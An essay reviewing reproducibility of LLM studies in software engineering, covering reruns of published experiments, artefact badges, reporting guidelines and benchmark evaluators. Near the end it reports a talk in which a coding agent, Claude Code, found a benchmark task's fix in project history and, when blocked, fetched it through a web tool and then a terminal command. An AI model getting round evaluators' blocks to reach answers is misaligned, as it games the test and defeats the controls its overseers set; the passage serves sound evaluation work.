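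Some details missing from a paper can be found in its artefact. Angermeir and colleagues found 18 artefacts that looked complete enough to run, and 15 of them set the temperature in the code. Only eight of the 18 specified a dated snapshot of the model, so anyone who runs the other ten today may get a different model.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, covered far more papers, 640 in all, from 2020 to 2025. They read each paper, opened its repository if it had one, and noted seven kinds of problem:

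| Problem | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | 35.9% | Code without a licence, or a model available only through a company's API |
| Code and execution | 35.5% | A private repository or missing scripts |
| Versioning | 32.2% | "The latest" model, or libraries without version numbers |
| Environment and tooling | 21.1% | No list of the software the experiment needs |
| Model | 9.2% | No prompts or inference settings |
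| Data | 8.0% | A dataset that nobody else can download |
| Documentation | 3.6% | No instructions for running the code |

Only 13.3% of the papers had none of these problems, but some of the others may still be repeatable. The first category includes reliance on a proprietary model, so even a fully documented study of GPT-4 could fall into it. The counts for other categories are probably too low. Siddiq and colleagues define missing prompts as a model problem and put 59 papers in that category, yet they also report that 199 papers didn't give their exact prompts.

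Code problems fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while versioning problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. The sample includes many journals, conferences and preprints up to January 2024, but only papers from three leading conferences after that. These stricter venues may explain part of the improvement in code, but they can't easily explain why versioning got worse, unless reviewers notice missing version numbers more often when there is more code to inspect.

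### Different samples, different percentages

Two other reviews addressed similar questions. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) examined 177 papers from ICSE's research track. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (Gomes, Selb and colleagues, 2026) looked at a different use of LLMs, as research instruments, for example to sort bug reports or screen papers for a literature review.

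| Review | Papers | Where they come from | What the reviewers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angermeir and colleagues | 85 | ICSE 2024, including short and industry papers, and seven ASE 2024 papers with artefact badges | Papers and artefacts, 18 of which they tried to run |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 640 | Many venues to January 2024, then ICSE, ASE and one similar conference | Papers and repositories |
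| Williams, Aleti and colleagues | 177 | ICSE research papers, 2023 to 2025 | Papers and whether their links worked |
| Gomes and colleagues | 50 | Twelve conferences and journals, 2020 to 2025 | Papers and replication packages |

Reviews differ widely on how often papers omit model settings. Angermeir and colleagues found that 66% of papers don't report the temperature. Williams, Aleti and colleagues found that 50% don't report the settings used to generate answers, while Siddiq and colleagues found that only 14% lack them. Siddiq and colleagues also searched the repository when the paper didn't give the settings, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The other two reviews both include ICSE 2024, but only one covers short papers, and only Angermeir and colleagues' figure is specific to temperature.

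Gomes and colleagues' figures look much better. They found the model's version reported for 65 of the 69 uses of an LLM in the 50 papers they examined. But they don't say whether they counted "GPT-4" without a date as a version, and their discussion lists versions among the details that papers often leave out. For 11 of the 69 uses, the model's configuration was only in the replication package. Few papers gave the date of the experiment, which would help readers work out which snapshot was used, and few tested an open model as a baseline.

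Reporting seems to be improving. In one conference track reviewed by Williams, Aleti and colleagues, the share of papers that gave their generation settings rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. But a paper that reports its settings can still come with an artefact that doesn't work, and readers can only find out by running it.

### Eighteen artefacts, five that ran

Angermeir and colleagues limited their reruns to studies that used OpenAI's models, which were 69 of the 85. Of these, 18 had artefacts that looked complete. Five researchers divided the 18 between them, put each experiment in a container and repaired what they could without changing the experiment. A second researcher reviewed every repair. Thirteen of the 18 still couldn't be used.

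They didn't ask the original researchers for help, because they wanted an independent test and thought that help might bias it. Some of the 13 might have worked after an email or two. The experiment therefore shows what a stranger can do with the published material, and a study that failed may still have had correct results.

They ran each of the remaining five studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. The limit affected only the most expensive, which they ran 15 times for about $450. The other four cost $30 to $40 each.

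### How they decided whether a result held up

Thirty runs give thirty values for each measure, and the published value will almost never match any of them exactly. Angermeir and colleagues used a method called the Bayesian bootstrap to decide whether it was close enough:

1. Give each of the 30 values a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the weighted values, which are the points with 2.5% of the total weight below and above them.
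3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new weights, and average each percentile.

About 95% of runs fall between the two averages. If the published value also falls between them, Angermeir and colleagues consider the result likely to be reproducible.

A weakness of the method is that its interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of the 30 values. Even if nothing had changed since the original study, a new run would fall outside that range about 6% of the time (2 in 31), or 12.5% of the time with 15 runs. With 30 runs, a study that reports 26 values would have all of them inside the range less than one time in five, assuming that the values vary independently. So it isn't very surprising that none of the five studies was fully reproduced.

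The interval is also wider when a measure varies more from run to run. If the measure varies a lot, almost any published value will fall inside the interval. If it is very stable, even a tiny difference can put the published value outside.

### What the five reruns found

These are some of the published values and the intervals from the reruns:

| Study and measure | Published | Interval in the reruns |
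|---|---|---|
| Translating code from Python, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Translating code from Go, success rate | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| Summarising Java code, score | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Summarising Python code, score | 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| Summarising PHP code, score | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 |
| Writing regular expressions, equivalent to the reference at first attempt | 11.8% | 7.5% to 9.2% |
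| Detecting vulnerabilities, precision | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities, accuracy | 51.8% | 50.3% to 53.8% |
| Parsing logs from Mac computers, score from 0 to 1 | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 |

The largest gap between published and repeated results is in code translation. Pan and colleagues tested seven models on five datasets, and Angermeir and colleagues repeated the part in which GPT-4 translates Python and Go programs into other languages. The best of the 15 reruns reached 56% for Python and 55% for Go, compared with the published 79.9% and 85.5%. Chance can't explain the 30-point difference for Go when the reruns differ from each other by no more than about ten points.

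Rerunning the code summarisation study by Ahmed and colleagues changed its conclusion as well as its scores. Their method adds automatically extracted facts about the code to a prompt that already contains similar examples, and the baseline is the same prompt without those facts. In the reruns, the method was still slightly ahead of the baseline in Java but fell behind it in Python and PHP. The baseline did better than published in Java and Python and worse in PHP. Most of the original experiments can't be repeated because they used a model that OpenAI has retired.

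In the study of regular expressions (patterns for searching text) led by Siddiq, only 5 of the 26 published values fell inside their intervals. Angermeir and colleagues note that the trends held, for instance that ten attempts did better than one. That is weak support, because the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds can't be lower than the chance that the first one does.

Zhou and colleagues' study of vulnerability detection is one of two that Angermeir and colleagues call partly reproducible, because about two thirds of its results fell inside their intervals. But some of those intervals are wide. With one prompt, GPT-3.5's precision ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, while its accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%.

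Those two ranges fit a model that rarely flags a function as vulnerable. If half of the test functions are vulnerable, which the published figures don't contradict, then a precision of 70% and an accuracy of 52%, roughly the middle of the two ranges, mean that the model flagged about 7% of the vulnerable functions and 3% of the clean ones. Precision is calculated only from the flagged functions, so a few more or fewer false alarms change it a lot but barely affect accuracy, which counts every function. The published precision of 75.2% passed the test, but it isn't a dependable property of the model. Angermeir and colleagues advise treating this success with caution.

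The remaining study, by Xiao and colleagues, used an LLM to turn raw log messages into structured records. Of its 32 published values, 25 fell inside the intervals from the reruns, and the others were close. One of the misses was for the Mac logs, where the reruns scored between 0.896 and 0.902, slightly better than the published 0.881.

### Ordinary faults and retired models

Most of the problems with the 18 artefacts are common in research code and had nothing to do with language models. Six artefacts lacked files that the code needed, and six didn't specify which versions of other software to install. Five had programming errors, such as file locations that existed only on the original researchers' computers. Four had incomplete instructions.

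The only problem specific to commercial LLMs was that companies retire them, which affected five of the 18 artefacts. Three of those five are among the 13 that never ran, and Angermeir and colleagues list at least one other fault for each. Keeping the old models available would therefore not have been enough to make any of the 13 run.

Retired models may become a bigger obstacle to repeating newer studies that are otherwise well documented. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked all fifteen models it named and found that ten were no longer available by mid-July 2026, so nobody can run the study as specified any more. The same check revealed a mistake in an earlier version, which had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu couldn't be reached. More likely, the study's own software gave up after 60 seconds and recorded a failed connection while those models were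 still reasoning.

When a rerun produces different numbers, it is often impossible to tell whether the model changed. Pan and colleagues' translation study didn't specify which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613. They also had to build an environment to run the translated programs, because the artefact didn't include one. The snapshot, the environment or an unrecorded setting could have lowered the score. For the summarisation study, Angermeir and colleagues suspect that a newer version of GPT-3.5 needs different prompts, but they also had to guess how to switch the method on because the artefact had no instructions.

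The regular-expression study is a little clearer, because the model certainly differed. The paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the code didn't, and the rerun used a version from January 2024. The artefact also lacked the program that grades the answers, which Angermeir and colleagues rebuilt from the documentation, so the model may not be the only cause.

OpenAI promises that a dated snapshot won't change. Angermeir and colleagues had hoped to test this, but too few of the studies fixed a snapshot. It is also unclear how many did, because they write in the text that the summarisation study gave no specific version but mark it as having one in their table of study characteristics.

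The discrepancy between the table and the text matters because they conclude from the table that fixing the snapshot didn't go with better reproducibility. If the table is right, two studies fixed a snapshot, and the results of one failed to reproduce while those of the other reproduced in part. If the text is right, only the log-parsing study fixed one, and its results came closest to being reproduced of the five. Five studies are too few to settle whether fixing the snapshot helps. The log-parsing scores were also near the maximum, which left less room for them to differ.

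### A repeat that came close

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) had much more success when they repeated part of FeedbackEval in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*. In FeedbackEval, Dai and colleagues gave models faulty Python programs with different kinds of feedback, such as the output of failed tests or simply a request to fix the code. Lalonde and colleagues used the original programs, feedback, grading scripts and temperature. GPT-4o repaired 55.55% of the programs on average, compared with the published 56.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%.

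The averages agree partly because differences cancel. FeedbackEval averages two benchmarks with equal weight. In the repeat, GPT-4o scored 3.4 points lower than published on HumanEval and 1.7 points higher on CoderEval, a set of functions from real projects. The largest difference was 6.9 points, on HumanEval with test feedback (78.7% in the repeat, 85.6% published). Test feedback was clearly the best kind on HumanEval in the published results, but in the repeat it was level with a bare request to fix the code.

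A comparison of prompts also came out differently. In the original, no change to the full prompt improved on it, but in the repeat, four of six changes did, including three that only removed part of the prompt. The differences are at most about four points, so they could be chance. Lalonde and colleagues describe their deviations as within the expected variation for LLM experiments, but unlike Angermeir and colleagues, they don't repeat the runs to measure that variation. The two teams therefore judged success differently. The summarisation study failed Angermeir and colleagues' test on differences of about one to three points, which would have looked like good agreement in Lalonde and colleagues' tables.

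This still seems like a successful repeat, since test feedback was the best kind of feedback overall for both models, as in the original. Lalonde and colleagues were helped by nearly complete artefacts and by both models still being available. Anthropic announced the retirement of the Claude snapshot during the study, and they finished those runs before the deadline. They could not repeat one experiment because it had used 100 tasks picked at random from CoderEval, and neither the list of tasks nor the tests were public.

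Repeating an experiment on the same programs doesn't show whether its conclusion holds elsewhere. When Lalonde and colleagues tried 50 Java tasks with logical errors, a bare request to fix the code led to 43 repairs and test feedback led to 41, too small a gap to be evidence that either works better. They also changed the model and how the bugs were created, so the result is weak evidence about Java itself.

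A good artefact can be useful even when a repeat study gets different results. Rudyk and colleagues got GPT-4o scores 6.5 points below those of the study they repeated. They had to drop 23 tasks because some of the model's answers contained no usable code, which could have explained the gap if those tasks had been easy. They used the original study's published package to recalculate its scores without those tasks. The scores changed by less than 0.1 points on average, which ruled out that explanation.

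### What an artefact badge tells a reader

Conferences award badges to papers whose artefacts meet certain standards. ACM's "available" badge means the material is in a permanent public archive. Its two "evaluated" badges mean reviewers have examined the material and found it complete and working ("functional"), or also documented well enough for others to build on ("reusable"). A separate badge covers results that another team has confirmed.

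Angermeir and colleagues found that eight artefacts with a "reusable" badge didn't meet its terms a year later. That is about half of the artefacts with this badge, which they total as 16, though their counts by conference add up to 15. Four of the eight were incomplete, three didn't work, and one had too little documentation. One of the three papers with only the "available" badge had a repository that no longer existed.

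It isn't clear whether the reviewers were too lenient or the artefacts decayed. Software that worked in 2024 can fail a year later because the libraries it depends on have changed, but library changes can't explain missing files. Somebody could have deleted the files, but a preliminary check suggested that most of the artefacts hadn't changed since the conferences, so the four incomplete ones were probably incomplete when they received the badge.

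A badge for a working artefact also doesn't show whether a rerun will produce the same numbers. The translation study had passed an artefact evaluation, but its reruns were the furthest from the published results.

Siddiq and colleagues found badges on 63 of their 640 papers, 34 of them from 2025. Subtracting those 34 from the totals for that year allows a comparison with papers that have no badge:

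| Problem, 2025 papers | With a badge (34) | Without a badge (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | 18% | 46% |
| Code and execution | 21% | 34% |
| Environment and tooling | 12% | 24% |
| Versioning | 50% | 39% |

Papers with badges had fewer problems with licences, code and software environments, so a badge is a useful sign of some care. The badge may not have caused that care, because researchers with tidy artefacts are more likely to apply for one. Versioning problems are the most likely to break an artefact later, but papers with badges did not have fewer of them, perhaps partly because missing version numbers are easier to notice in a public repository.

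Siddiq and colleagues also state that over 40% of the "functional" artefacts from 2024 and 2025 fail within months. They describe inspecting repositories but don't report running these artefacts again. In their table, 11 of the 24 artefacts (46%) have a versioning problem, so the figure may count artefacts that are likely to fail and isn't reliable as a measured failure rate.

In Williams, Aleti and colleagues' review, 18.6% of the LLM papers had an "available" badge, compared with 41.4% of the other papers at ICSE in the same three years. Nine of the LLM papers had links that no longer worked, and two of these had the badge.

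### What it costs the next team

A team trying to improve Ahmed and colleagues' summarisation method would naturally add an idea of its own to it. In Python and PHP, however, that method now does worse than the plain prompt with examples. If the new idea gained half a point, the team might publish an improvement over the earlier method while still scoring below the plain prompt, and it would notice only if it ran that prompt too.

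The translation result could mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a new method translates 65% of Python programs correctly. It looks like a failure next to the published 79.9%, and the team may drop it, but it looks like a large advance next to the 52% or so that GPT-4 reached in the reruns. If the 28-point gap comes from how the programs were run, the right baseline depends on which set-up the new method used.

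Without the original model snapshot and settings, nobody can tell whether a published score is a lower bound on what today's models would achieve, an upper bound, or the product of one particular set-up. Some researchers might still treat old results as a lower bound, since models keep improving. Angermeir and colleagues reject this because the translation and summarisation scores fell, but they can't show that the model caused the fall.

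Missing details can also make a correct result impossible to build on. Dai and colleagues' experiment on repairing code over several rounds of feedback used 100 tasks that they didn't list. Another team can test a new method on its own 100 tasks, but it can't know whether they are easier or harder than the original ones. A text file with the task numbers, together with the tests for those tasks, would have solved the problem.

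## Rules for reporting experiments in full

Publishing a list of 100 task numbers takes a minute, but people can forget to do it. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to write down in advance all such details that a later team might need.

### Eight guidelines for seven kinds of study

The first papers only called for rules. In 2024, Sallou and colleagues listed closed models, leaked test data and results that nobody can reproduce as the main risks of LLM studies in software engineering, and suggested remedies for each. After a meeting in Barcelona the same year, another group argued in a position paper that the field needed guidelines. That group grew to 22 researchers and published the full guidelines (Baltes and colleagues) in August 2025, then revised them in February and May 2026.

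The guidelines cover seven kinds of study. In four, the LLM helps the researchers by labelling data, judging quality, combining material from many sources or standing in for human participants. The other three are studies of how developers use LLMs, of new tools built on LLMs, and of how models score on benchmarks.

A "must" is a requirement, while a "should" is a recommendation that researchers may set aside if they briefly explain why. The same rule can be a "must" for some kinds of study and a "should" for others.

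| Guideline | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Declare LLM use | Name the model and explain how and where the study used it | Give the purpose and expected benefit |
| Model version and settings | Give the exact version, settings and date | List default settings, checksums and numerical precision |
| System and prompts | Describe the system and publish all prompts | Publish full tool descriptions and explain how the prompts developed |
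| Session records | Share full logs in studies of how people use LLMs | Share logs in other studies |
| Baselines, benchmarks and measures | Justify each benchmark and measure, and use statistical tests in comparisons | Repeat runs, include a non-LLM baseline and sort the failures by type |
| Open model | Include one in benchmarking studies | Include one in most other studies |
| Human checks | Define what people are judging | Compare LLM output with human judgement where no benchmark fits |
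| Limitations | Discuss leaked data, randomness and how far results generalise | Justify the computing resources used |

The paper itself should state the model's version, its settings and the date of the experiment. Baltes and colleagues recommend listing default settings too, because a provider can change a default later. For an open model, they recommend a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. If a paper gives the tag and checksum of a model in Ollama (a program for running open models), another team can download the model with one command and check that the files match. Commercial models have no equivalent. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that shows when its system has changed, but customers can't switch back to the earlier version.

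Researchers must also publish every prompt, with exceptions for confidential material. If software builds the prompts from a template, they must publish the template with some filled-in examples. For coding agents, they must describe any project instructions that the agent loads automatically, such as an AGENTS.md file, and summarise the tools the model could use. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether another team could use the same prompts in the same way. They don't expect researchers to justify every word of a prompt.

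A paper also has to explain why each measure suits its question, and it isn't enough that earlier papers used the same measure. This rule could make results harder to compare if every team chose its own measure, so Baltes and colleagues also recommend reporting the established ones. A team that changes a benchmark should report scores on both the original and the changed version where feasible.

The rules require a statistical test for comparisons but only recommend repeated runs, so a paper can meet every requirement with one run per system. A paired test on the individual tasks would still guard against many chance differences, but readers wouldn't learn how much each system's score varies between runs.

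Measures are easy to misunderstand. SWE-bench gives no credit to a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests, yet Baltes and colleagues themselves describe it as calculating the percentage of tests that a patch passes.

The guidelines are least clear about scaffolds, the software around the model, in benchmarking studies. A general rule requires researchers to describe the exact architecture of any agent system, but the advice for benchmarking studies is only that they "should" describe the scaffold. This is a weak rule for the studies in which readers are most likely to credit the whole score to the model.

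### A checklist for people who build benchmarks

In *Position: Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Their checklist, HOW2BENCH, has 55 items: 4 on design, 19 on construction, 12 on running the models, 10 on analysis and 10 on release. Each item has one of three priority levels, so a team short of time can do the most important ones first.

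These are some of the gaps they found:

| Missing from the benchmark | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Attention to coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests run | 85.0% |
| Any step against contamination | 79.8% |
| Removal of duplicate tasks | 67.1% |
| Repeated runs | 66.1% |
| Any quality check of the data | 46% |
| The prompts | 38.2% |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the figure for coverage is 82.5% and the one for repeated runs 66.6%.)

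The table partly reflects what papers left out, because Cao and colleagues counted a step as missing unless the paper mentioned it. A team that removed duplicates without reporting it counts as one that never did. The 85% figure for ignoring coverage also can't apply to all 672 benchmarks, since that would be 571. Cao and colleagues count 123 benchmarks that ignored coverage in 2025 and describe this as nearly equal to the total for the previous ten years, which makes about 250 in all. The percentage probably applies only to benchmarks that come with tests.

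Cao and colleagues warn that the number of flawed benchmarks keeps growing, but their figures don't show that the typical benchmark is getting worse. The number of evaluations with no repeated runs rose from 31 in 2023 to 205 in 2025, but the number of benchmarks also grew quickly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the proportion of benchmarks built with attention to data quality has grown. The number with some human checking rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

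They also surveyed 49 researchers, 21 of whom had built code benchmarks, to find out whether the gaps came from a lack of awareness or resources, or from poor incentives. The clearest findings were about awareness. All 49 agreed that a checklist would improve benchmarks, but 16% didn't know that data needs cleaning, and half of those had already published a benchmark paper. More than 40% thought it unimportant to record and publish the hardware and software used in an experiment.

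Cao and colleagues report that researchers often knew they should clean data or repeat experiments but lacked the time. They call for changes in how the field rewards research, but they report no answers from participants about incentives. It is also easy to agree with a checklist in a questionnaire, so the answers show that researchers like the idea but are weaker evidence for the checklist than a trial in which some teams used it and others didn't.

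### Publishing the scaffold and the audit with the score

In 2026, two groups proposed requiring the missing scaffold description. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to accept a score only if it comes with the model, the scaffold's version, the dataset's version and a hash (a checksum) of the software environment the agent ran in. Each submission would also include at least one extra experiment that changes something other than the model, such as the scaffold, and compares the result with a fixed baseline.

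Their minimum list is short enough to enforce, but it omits reasoning effort, which they say can change output quality. Two submissions could match on all four items and still differ by twenty points because one ran at low effort.

Zhang and colleagues propose a longer form, the "harness card", which divides a scaffold into seven layers:

- execution, including network access and limits on time and steps
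- tools and how the scaffold reports their errors
- context, including what the scaffold drops or summarises
- scheduling, such as when it retries or stops
- observability, meaning which logs it keeps
- verification of the model's output
- governance, meaning which actions the agent may take without permission

They published such a card, along with a full specification, for an experiment with three models in three scaffolds. It lets readers judge the experiment better than the scores alone would. For example, the weakest scaffold didn't retry after a tool failed, while the other two tried up to three times, so part of the gain from the better scaffolds comes from comparing them with a deliberately bare baseline.

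But even this record is incomplete. The form requires network access, yet neither the example card nor the specification mentions it. The specification also says that the models ran in their providers' "default configurations" without giving the temperature or reasoning effort, so a reader would have to find out what the defaults were in April 2026.

Disclosing the system is not enough if the benchmark is faulty. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail explaining how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what the maintainers did about leaked answers. The leaderboard would also show a second score for any subset of cleaner tasks.

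Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI, which withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-Bench Pro but didn't publish its verdict on each task. This makes old scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model solved 400 of Verified's 500 tasks. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 500, so the model's score on the other 418 could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the 82 it solved. With a list of the 82, anyone who had the model's task-by-task results could calculate the exact score.

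Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it was checked, and gave no results for other companies' models.

### Levels of reproducibility in place of a badge

Artefact badges, as the previous section described, mostly certify that material was available or worked on the day a reviewer tried it. Siddiq and colleagues propose a Reproducibility Maturity Model that grades an artefact on five aspects: access to the material, description of the computing environment, fixed versions, how easily the whole experiment runs, and licences. The grades run from 0 to 3:

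| Level | What another team would find |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missing files, unspecified versions or unclear rights |
| 1 | Code that works now with some manual effort but may soon break |
| 2 | A largely automated experiment with every version fixed, stored permanently and licensed for reuse |
| 3 | Everything in level 2, and an outside team has reproduced the results without changing anything |

The distinction between levels 1 and 2 is useful because badges don't show it. Level 3 is optional because authors can't make others repeat their study.

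The levels need clearer boundaries, though. Siddiq and colleagues put 85 of their 640 papers (13.3%) at level 2. But that level requires a description of the hardware, and they also report that 572 papers don't mention hardware, so at most 68 could qualify.

Level 2 also requires permanent storage and a licence for the model. A careful study of a commercial model could fail both requirements, while a less careful study of an open model might meet them. A single level would hide that difference, so the five separate grades are more informative.

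### One record, filled in

Here is a record for paper B, which reported 66% on 500 tasks with a newer snapshot than paper A's. Only the benchmark and the scaffold are real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified, all 500, with the dataset's revision code |
| Tests | Original hidden tests, with the version number of the grading program |
| Measure | Resolved tasks divided by 500; a crash or an empty patch counts as a failure |
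| Model | examplemodel-2026-08-14, from its developer's own API, 3 to 5 October 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 (both defaults), effort "high", context limit 200,000 tokens |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent with its version number and standard prompt, unmodified; one terminal tool; at most 250 steps |
| Machine | 4 processors and 8 GB of memory per task; 60 minutes per task and 2 minutes per command; network blocked except for the model |
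| Attempts | One per task |
| Result | 330 resolved (66.0%); 14 runs hit the time limit, and 6 of those passed |
| Baseline | examplemodel-2026-02-10 with everything else the same: 305 resolved (61.0%) |
| Files | Every patch, log and test result, listed by task, in a permanent archive |
| Known gaps | The fixes were public before the model's training ended; the provider doesn't disclose numerical precision |

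The baseline, which the bare 66% lacked, lets readers compare the newer snapshot with the older one, and the files show which tasks only one of them solved. If the newer one alone solved 55 tasks and the older one alone solved 30, McNemar's test gives (55 − 30)²/(55 + 30) ≈ 7.4, for a p-value of about 0.007. The newer snapshot would then very probably be better in this scaffold and on this kind of task.

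The record also lets readers adjust the score to match other papers. OpenAI has listed the 23 Verified tasks it left out of its own runs. If system B resolved 12 of them, its score on OpenAI's 477 tasks would be 318/477, or 66.7%. To compare B with a study that counts every timeout as a failure, readers can subtract the six late passes from its total on all 500 tasks, which gives 324/500, or 64.8%.

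A comparison with paper A is still difficult. If A's 300 tasks are SWE-bench Lite, the two papers share 93 tasks, and paper A would have to publish its first-attempt results for each of them. If A used the same older snapshot as B, readers could then compare A's results with B's run of that snapshot, and the main remaining differences would be the scaffold and settings. With so few tasks, the margin of error would still be large, about nine percentage points either way if the two systems disagreed on a fifth of them.

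Some results can't be compared even when they are reported in full. Suppose a competitor reports 70% for another model in Claude Code, with network access allowed. The record would show that the model, scaffold and network access all differ, which should stop readers from crediting the four-point difference to the model. But finding out how much each difference contributed would take more experiments. The record also states that the model may have seen the fixes in training, but it doesn't correct the score for this.

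### Space, money and trade secrets

Conference papers have strict page limits, but the record above takes up less than half a page. Baltes and colleagues want the essentials in the paper and most of the bulky material, such as full prompts and logs, in a supplement. If even the essentials don't fit, they prefer moving them to the supplement to leaving them out. Links to supplements can stop working, so Siddiq and colleagues recommend archives such as Zenodo over an ordinary project page.

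The cost of following a rule depends on whether it requires more writing or more experiments. Listing the temperature and the time limit adds no expense if researchers note them at the start. The extra experiment that Gorinova and colleagues want could mean rerunning all 500 tasks, which would cost about $1,450 at $2.90 per task, the cost in a recent evaluation in Claude Code. Running only a sample can cost much less. Zhang and colleagues tested their three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks and report a total cost of about $216. Researchers pay no per-request fee for an open model that they run on their own hardware.

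Companies often keep the prompts and inner workings of their scaffolds secret. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report what they can see, including the tool's version and the date, and to list what they can't see as a limitation. They also distinguish between a tool that researchers are studying and one they use to measure something else. A study of how well Claude Code fixes bugs is legitimate, although its contribution is weaker because parts of Claude Code are secret. A study that uses Claude Code only to compare two models is harder to justify, because Baltes and colleagues want researchers to disclose their measuring instruments in full.

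A company could also disclose much of its setup without revealing its prompts. Time limits, network access and what happens when the context fills up can all change a score, and they are unlikely to be trade secrets.

### When the model is gone

Once a model is retired, others can't rerun an experiment that used it, even if the report is complete. For commercial models, Baltes and colleagues suggest saving the logs and also testing an open model, so that others can repeat at least part of the study. They compare saving logs to keeping interview transcripts, since a person might also answer differently two months later.

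Saved patches are especially valuable in coding studies because they can be graded again without the model. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened unfair tests and Yu and colleagues wrote stricter ones, both teams regraded patches that agents had already produced. If a study publishes only its percentage, later researchers can't regrade its results once the provider shuts down the model. Archived patches let them correct the score when somebody finds a faulty test, but not try the old model on new tasks or in a better scaffold.

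### Are the rules changing anything?

Researchers can fill in a form without making their study easier to repeat. Many papers with artefact badges, for example, still had versioning problems. Baltes and colleagues also warn about limitations sections that list general worries about LLMs without explaining how they affect the study. They advise reviewers that missing details usually call for a minor revision and rarely for rejection, so a "must" has little force unless a journal or conference enforces it. Gorinova and colleagues propose that leaderboards reject incomplete submissions, which would put more pressure on researchers to report in full.

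There is no good evidence that any software engineering venue has made the LLM guidelines compulsory. Siddiq and colleagues compared the policies of 28 venues as of November 2025. Several machine-learning and language-processing conferences required authors to complete a reporting checklist, a practice that NeurIPS began in 2019, but none of the 18 software engineering journals and conferences had one. They relied on artefact reviews, badges and statements about where to find the data, and some only encouraged sharing.

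The 2027 calls for submissions don't suggest a major change. ICSE's *Call for Artifacts Submissions* still uses version 1.1 of ACM's general badge standard, which dates from 2020. It does invite researchers to apply for badges for their older papers if a peer-reviewed publication has reproduced the results. The *Call for Papers* for FSE, another leading software engineering conference, says that papers with public tools and data are "especially encouraged".

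The rise in papers that give their generation settings, mentioned in the previous section, came before the guidelines, so they can't have caused it. More papers may also be sharing their material. Salsabil and colleagues found public artefacts for 79% of the LLM papers they checked from ICSE 2026, while Angermeir and colleagues found code or data for 59% of the 2024 papers they checked. The second sample includes short papers, which may explain part of the gap.

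However, Siddiq and colleagues found no reproducibility problem in 11.2% of papers from 2025, slightly below the 13.3% for all years together, even though badges had become much more common. A proper test of the rules would compare papers from a venue before and after it adopted them with papers from similar venues that hadn't, and try to rerun a sample from each.

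## Shared benchmarks and fixed test conditions

Readers of a complete record can see that two scores come from different scaffolds, time limits and network rules, but they still can't compare the scores. The other remedy is to remove these differences by having one evaluator run every model on the same tasks with the same software.

### Three evaluators and their rules

Vals AI and Epoch AI test models under fixed conditions on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, does the same on SWE-Bench Pro and explains its method in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

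| | Vals AI | CAIS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 500 of Verified | The 731 public tasks of Pro | 484 of Verified |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus-2 | Its own simple loop |
| Tools | A terminal | A terminal | A terminal and two file-editing tools |
| Main limit per task | The model's highest token limit | 100 minutes | 2 million new tokens and 20 million reused ones |
| Network | Not stated | GitHub blocked | Blocked |

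Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified page explains that models get a single tool so that the scaffold helps them very little and differences in scores should come from the models. The SWE-bench team follows the same policy on its leaderboard, where it fixes faults in mini-SWE-agent and clarifies the prompt but doesn't tune either to raise scores. Epoch AI's two extra tools follow designs from Anthropic and OpenAI, so models from both companies have a familiar tool to use.

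Models tested under the same rules may still run at different settings. Vals AI runs each model in its provider's default configuration, so one model may reason far longer than another only because its provider chose a higher default. On Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, which covers a benchmark of 34 very long tasks, every model runs at maximum effort. This removes the effect of provider defaults, but a buyer learns little about how the models perform at the cheaper settings most people use.

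Evaluators also have to keep models from finding the answers. Ibragim Badertdinov, who helped build SWE-rebench, described in a 2026 talk how Claude Code found the developer's fix in a project's later history. When the team blocked other routes, the agent fetched the original discussion with a web tool and then with a terminal command. CAIS hides the history and blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that stronger models may find a way around this. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access, which leaves fewer ways to find the answers.

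Badertdinov recommends reproducing a published score before trusting a new set-up. CAIS did this by running three versions of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. CAIS's scores were 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's, close enough to rule out a badly broken set-up.

Central evaluations also depend on someone having the time and money to run them. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the SWE-bench team's full run of current models but noted that the team rarely updates its official leaderboard.

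### What a fixed scaffold can hide

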